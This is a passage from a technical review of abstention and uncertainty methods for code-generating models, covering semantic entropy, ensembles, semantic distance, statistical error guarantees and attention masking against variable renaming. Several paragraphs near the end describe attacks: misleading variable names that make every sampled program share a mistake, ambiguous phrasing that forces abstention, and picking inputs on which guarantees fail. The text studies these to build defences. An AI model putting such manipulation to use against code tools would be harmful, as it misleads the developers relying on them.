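*When to Answer and When to Defer* (2026), also by Rathnasuriya and Yang, proposes a framework that would bring back trained abstention. A classifier could have an abstention head, a separate output that learns to recognise inputs the model is likely to get wrong, much like SelectiveNet's selection output. It could instead have a reject class, an extra label like Bielik and Vechev's "abstain". A model that writes code could learn caution from a reward for programs that pass validation. For models already in use, the framework recalibrates their scores and applies a threshold.

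Abstaining would also trigger a second attempt at the problem. After a classifier abstains, a static analyser, which examines code without running it, could check the program. If a model has trouble writing a program, the system could add documentation to the prompt, clarify the request or split it into smaller tasks.

Most of this is untested. Rathnasuriya and Yang compared 16 uncertainty scores and tested two ways of recalibrating models after training, but they report no experiments with abstention heads, reject classes, reward-based training or the follow-up tools.

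*Beyond Confidence* tests two methods. The first is Platt scaling with extra weight on wrong predictions. When DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote short Python programs, this lowered its expected calibration error from 22.3% to 7.2%. At 80% coverage, more than 70% of the accepted programs were correct. The second method trains a small model to predict from a classifier's raw class scores whether the classifier's answer is right. On defect prediction, it raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-Coder-7B and Qwen-Coder-7B from between 78% and 80% at full coverage to above 90% at 80% coverage.

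The second method has an advantage over ordinary recalibration because it uses all the class scores instead of only one. It can therefore change the order of the predictions and which ones are rejected. But it learns from unedited programs, so its training does not keep the score steady when someone renames a variable. An abstention head trained on the same data would have the same weakness.

### Ten programs for one request

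Models that write code need a different kind of score, because many different programs can be correct. A model may be unsure whether to write a `for` loop or a `while` loop but quite sure what the program should do. The solution is to compare what programs do:

1. Ask the model for several programs.
2. Run them all on the same inputs.
3. Group the programs that give the same outputs.
4. Abstain if the programs are spread over too many groups. Otherwise, return a program from the largest group.

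Suppose someone asks a model for a JavaScript function that returns the red component of a colour. The model writes ten programs, and a tool runs each on three colours. The third colour, "#f80", is the standard short form of "#ff8800".

| Number of programs | Method | "#ff8800" | "#000000" | "#f80" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Drop the "#", read a base-16 number, shift | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | The same, but expand short colours first | 255 | 0 | 255 |
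| 1 | Forget to drop the "#" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three groups hold shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A common measure of the spread is semantic entropy,

H = −Σ p_s · ln p_s

where p_s is the share of programs in group s. Here H = 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten programs agreed and 2.30 if each behaved differently. With a threshold of 0.5, the model abstains.

The result depends on the test inputs. Without "#f80", the first two groups would merge, the entropy would fall to 0.33, and the model would answer. It might then return one of the seven programs that fail on short colours.

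### When a model repeats its mistake

Agreement among a model's programs is weak evidence that they are correct if the model keeps making the same mistake. Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, measured how often this happens on the easy problems in LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest tasks. They took six programs per problem from one model and looked at the problems where at least three were wrong. At least five of the six programs behaved identically and were wrong on 49% of these problems for Qwen3-8B and 31% for GLM4-9B. The figure fell to 6% when they took three programs from each model.

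Ensemble semantic entropy averages each group's share of the programs from two models and computes the entropy of the result. This equals the average entropy within each model plus a term for the disagreement between them. If one model writes six programs with the same bug and the other writes six with a different bug, each model's own entropy is 0, but the combined entropy is ln 2, or 0.69, so an entropy threshold can detect the problem. If both models make the same mistake, the combined entropy is still 0.

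In the main test, Wei and colleagues used 12 programs per problem and set the threshold so that the system accepted 5% of the wrong solutions. At that rate, Qwen3-8B alone accepted 40% of the correct solutions, while Qwen3-8B as the main model with a second model accepted 72%.

They don't report coverage, but it follows from their other figures. If s is the share of problems with a correct solution, and the system accepts a share a of the correct solutions and b of the wrong ones, then

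share of right decisions = a · s + (1 − b) · (1 − s)

coverage = a · s + b · (1 − s)

Wei and colleagues report the share of correct decisions, which can be used to calculate s and then the coverage. They label it as the result for a 10% limit on wrong solutions, but it only fits the 5% limit. At the 10% limit, the share for Qwen3-Coder-30B with a partner would have to be between 77% and 90%, but they report 63%. At the 5% limit, all five scores they tested give the same s for each model. The table shows the resulting estimates.

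| Main model | Correct at full coverage | Coverage, one model | Error among answers, one model | Coverage, two models | Error among answers, two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56% | 24% | 9% | 43% | 5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 70% | 14% | 11% | 36% | 4% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 89% | 36% | 2% | 54% | 1% |

Adding the second model raised coverage by half or more and lowered the error rate. Because s is the same with one model and with two, the gain comes from better decisions about when to answer, not from better programs. For gpt-oss-20B, a strong model, lowering the error rate from 11% to 1% still meant withholding about 40% of its correct solutions.

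The paper's headline 53.4% improvement in accuracy is relative. It comes from Qwen3-Coder-30B, whose share of correct decisions rose from 41% to 63%.

Wei and colleagues also used abstention to decide when to call a larger model. Two smaller models wrote ten programs and repaired them using the problem's public tests. The system accepted a solution if enough programs passed those tests and the passing programs behaved alike. It accepted solutions to 69.8% of the problems, and 92.1% of those solutions passed the hidden tests. A 485-billion-parameter model handled the rest. The full system solved 86.1% of the problems and needed 65% less computation than a method that used the large model throughout, which solved 87.7%.

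Both signals mattered. When the system used only agreement to decide, 74.4% of the accepted solutions were correct, compared with 68.4% when it used only the public tests. Type inference has no direct equivalent of a public test, since a predicted type cannot be run.

### How much the programs disagree

Semantic entropy treats two programs that differ on one input in ten like two that differ on all ten. He, Sharma and David (2026), in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, take the size of the difference into account. Their distance between two groups is roughly the share of inputs on which the outputs differ, with adjustments for crashes. One of their scores compares the first program the model wrote with all the others:

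uncertainty = Σ p_s · d_s

where p_s is the share of programs in group s and d_s is that group's distance from the first program's group. In the colour example, the other two groups each differ from the largest on one input in three. If the first program is in the largest group, the uncertainty is 0.2 · 1/3 + 0.1 · 1/3 = 0.1.

Two LiveCodeBench problems show why distance can matter. For each problem, the ten sampled programs split into groups of eight and two, so the semantic entropy is 0.50.

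| | Replace every digit with the largest | Pour water between a glass and a mug |
|---|---|---|
| Group of the first program | The eight | The two |
| Distance between the groups | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| First program | Correct | Wrong |

In the digit problem, the groups differ on one input, a negative number that makes two programs crash. The other eight would turn −12 into 222, which is little better than crashing, so this disagreement is weak evidence about whether the programs solve the real problem. In the water problem, both groups are wrong, so returning a program from the larger one would not have helped.

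The contrast depends on both distance and the first program's group, though He and colleagues attribute it to distance alone. If the first program in the water problem had been one of the eight, the uncertainty would have been 0.20 instead of 0.80.

On all of LiveCodeBench, this distance score ranked wrong programs above correct ones with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.84 for four models, including Claude Opus 4.5. A version of semantic entropy that uses a language model to judge whether two programs are equivalent reached 0.61 to 0.69. Most of the difference seems to come from running the programs. In an appendix, what appears to be plain entropy over the same groups reached 0.824 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.844 for the distance score.

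He and colleagues also tested an abstention threshold with GPT-4o-mini. They aimed to accept at most 5% of the wrong programs but accepted 6.4%, and 74.5% of the decisions to accept or reject were right. GPT-4o-mini solves 49% of the problems on its first attempt, so these figures imply that coverage was about 30% and that about 11% of the accepted programs were wrong. Both estimates are rough because the share of right decisions varied by almost ten percentage points between parts of the data.

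The results of the two studies aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different models and versions of LiveCodeBench. In both, though, the score measures whether programs written from the same prompt agree. An attacker who can edit the prompt, or code that the prompt includes, could exploit this. A misleading variable name might cause the same mistake in every program, so that the model answers confidently, and an ambiguous phrase might make correct programs disagree, which forces an abstention. A second model would help against the misleading name only if it didn't make the same mistake. Models trained on similar data may share such weaknesses, as the three bug detectors that Suneja and colleagues tested did.

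### Guarantees for ordinary inputs

An abstention threshold that gave few errors on one set of problems may give more on the next. Jeong, Kim and Park (2025), in *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation*, therefore choose the threshold so that, with a stated confidence, the error rate among the answers the model gives stays below a limit.

The method starts with calibration problems that have known solutions. A fuzzer, which generates varied inputs automatically, runs each known solution to produce hundreds of tests. These tests show which of the model's programs are correct. For each candidate threshold, the method counts the errors among the answered problems and calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be. It then picks the lowest threshold that keeps this upper bound within the limit, so the model answers as often as possible.

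The upper bound can be well above the observed rate. Suppose a model answers 50 calibration problems without an error. If its true error rate were 4.5%, it would still have a 10% chance of making no errors, since 0.955⁵⁰ is about 0.1. So 50 correct answers only show, with 90% confidence, that the error rate is below 4.5%. (Jeong and colleagues add a correction for trying several thresholds and a margin for mistakes in the tests.)

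With the error limit set at 30%, GPT-4o's error rate on APPS, a set of Python problems, fell from 43% to 22%, and the model answered 34% of the problems. Without the margin for imperfect tests, it answered 46% of the problems and its error rate was 28%, but the guarantee no longer held. On an easier set called Mercury, GPT-4o was already within the limit and answered 99.8% of the problems. For CodeLlama 13B, no threshold met the limit because the model's confidence predicted its errors too poorly.

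The default score in these experiments is the average log-probability of the program's tokens. Adding the results of some held-out tests to the score helped cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's error rate on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, from 49% to 15% at 58% coverage.

A model can also abstain on part of a program. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-based Code Generation*, remove uncertain branches from the syntax tree and leave holes for a programmer to fill. Their method, RisCoSet, solves

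minimise the number of nodes removed

subject to Σ −log P(v) ≤ λ, summed over the remaining nodes v

where P(v) is the probability the model gave node v after the nodes above it. Removing a node also removes everything below it, and by default the method may cut only one branch. A smaller λ removes more code. Xu and colleagues choose λ by statistical tests on calibration problems, so that, with high confidence, at least a set share of the partial programs can be completed correctly.

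Removing parts of a generated program resembles abstention in type inference, where the model could answer at one position and abstain at the next. It also has the same trivial solution as Bielik and Vechev's loss at a payoff of 1, which is to abstain on everything. An empty program can always be completed correctly, so a guarantee that the remaining code can be completed correctly means little unless the amount of code removed is also reported. In one MBPP experiment, a target of 81% required removing about half of the nodes on average, and a target of 63% required removing only 3%. On the same dataset, RisCoSet removed up to 24.5% less code than the best earlier method.

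Both guarantees, like Geifman and El-Yaniv's, assume that the calibration problems and the new ones are drawn independently from the same distribution. For a related method, *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) makes a slightly weaker assumption, exchangeability, which means that the examples are equally likely to arrive in any order. Its guarantee also holds only on average over all inputs, so it doesn't apply to any particular one.

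An attacker can break these assumptions without editing any prompts. If GPT-4o is wrong on 22% of the APPS problems it answers, someone who finds those problems can submit only them, and every answer will be wrong. The guarantee still holds for ordinary inputs, but it doesn't apply to this selection. An attacker who can also edit prompts has many more inputs to choose from.

One possible repair is to calibrate on attacked inputs. A tester could replace each calibration problem with the most harmful edited version that a fixed search finds, then choose the threshold as before. The guarantee would also hold for attacked inputs if the attacker used the same search on new problems from the same source. It would fail against a stronger search, or one that adapts to the final threshold. The stricter threshold would probably also lower coverage, and abstentions forced by the attack would still not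 count as errors.

### Blocking attention between tokens

Bielik and Vechev's other safeguard, removing edges from the program graph, has a possible counterpart in transformers, the networks behind large language models. In each layer, a transformer updates a token's state with a weighted sum over the tokens it can read:

update for token i = Σ_j a_ij · v_j

where v_j is information from token j and a_ij is the attention weight. Setting a_ij to zero blocks the direct influence of token j on token i in that layer, just as deleting an edge does in a graph.

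To keep `hex` from influencing the `parseInt` call, the mask has to cut every indirect path between them as well as the direct link. Even if the call can't attend to `hex`, it may attend to a bracket or a dot that attended to `hex` in an earlier layer. There are also far more links to choose from than in a program graph. In a file of 1,000 tokens, a model that reads from left to right has 499,500 links from a token to an earlier one, and they carry no labels such as "identifier to call". A parser could supply the labels, and refinement could then select which kinds of link to keep.

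Even a complete mask might not make the prediction independent of the name, because transformers use token positions. If the new name splits into more tokens than the old one, every later token shifts. The guarantee that refinement gives for renaming would therefore also require positions that don't depend on how many tokens a name has.

Existing methods are only a partial solution. *CodeFort* (2024), which trains code-writing models to be robust, mentions refinement alongside a method that hides random input tokens during training. Random hiding discourages a model from relying on any single token, but the model receives all the tokens when it makes a prediction after training. *CodeFort*'s own masking leaves edited tokens in the input and excludes them only from the loss, so that the model doesn't learn to write unnatural names.

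GraphCodeBERT comes closer because it masks some attention links according to how data flows between variables. But ordinary code tokens can still attend to one another, so a name can influence the whole prediction. In Li and colleagues' experiments, renaming identifiers made most of its correct predictions on defect detection wrong. This suggests that adding program structure is not enough while code tokens can still attend to one another, though it is not evidence against a stricter mask.

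A simpler way to get part of the guarantee is to rename every variable before the model reads the program, for example to `v1` and `v2` in order of appearance. If `hex` and `color` both become `v1`, the model receives the same input, so renaming variables can't change its answer or force it to abstain. This needs no mask and no access to the model's internals. It doesn't protect against structural edits or changed constants, and it removes useful names from code that nobody has tampered with. Neutral names may be less misleading than the irrelevant names that hurt GPT-5.2's performance in Spiess and colleagues' tests, but a model would probably need further training to work well without the original names.
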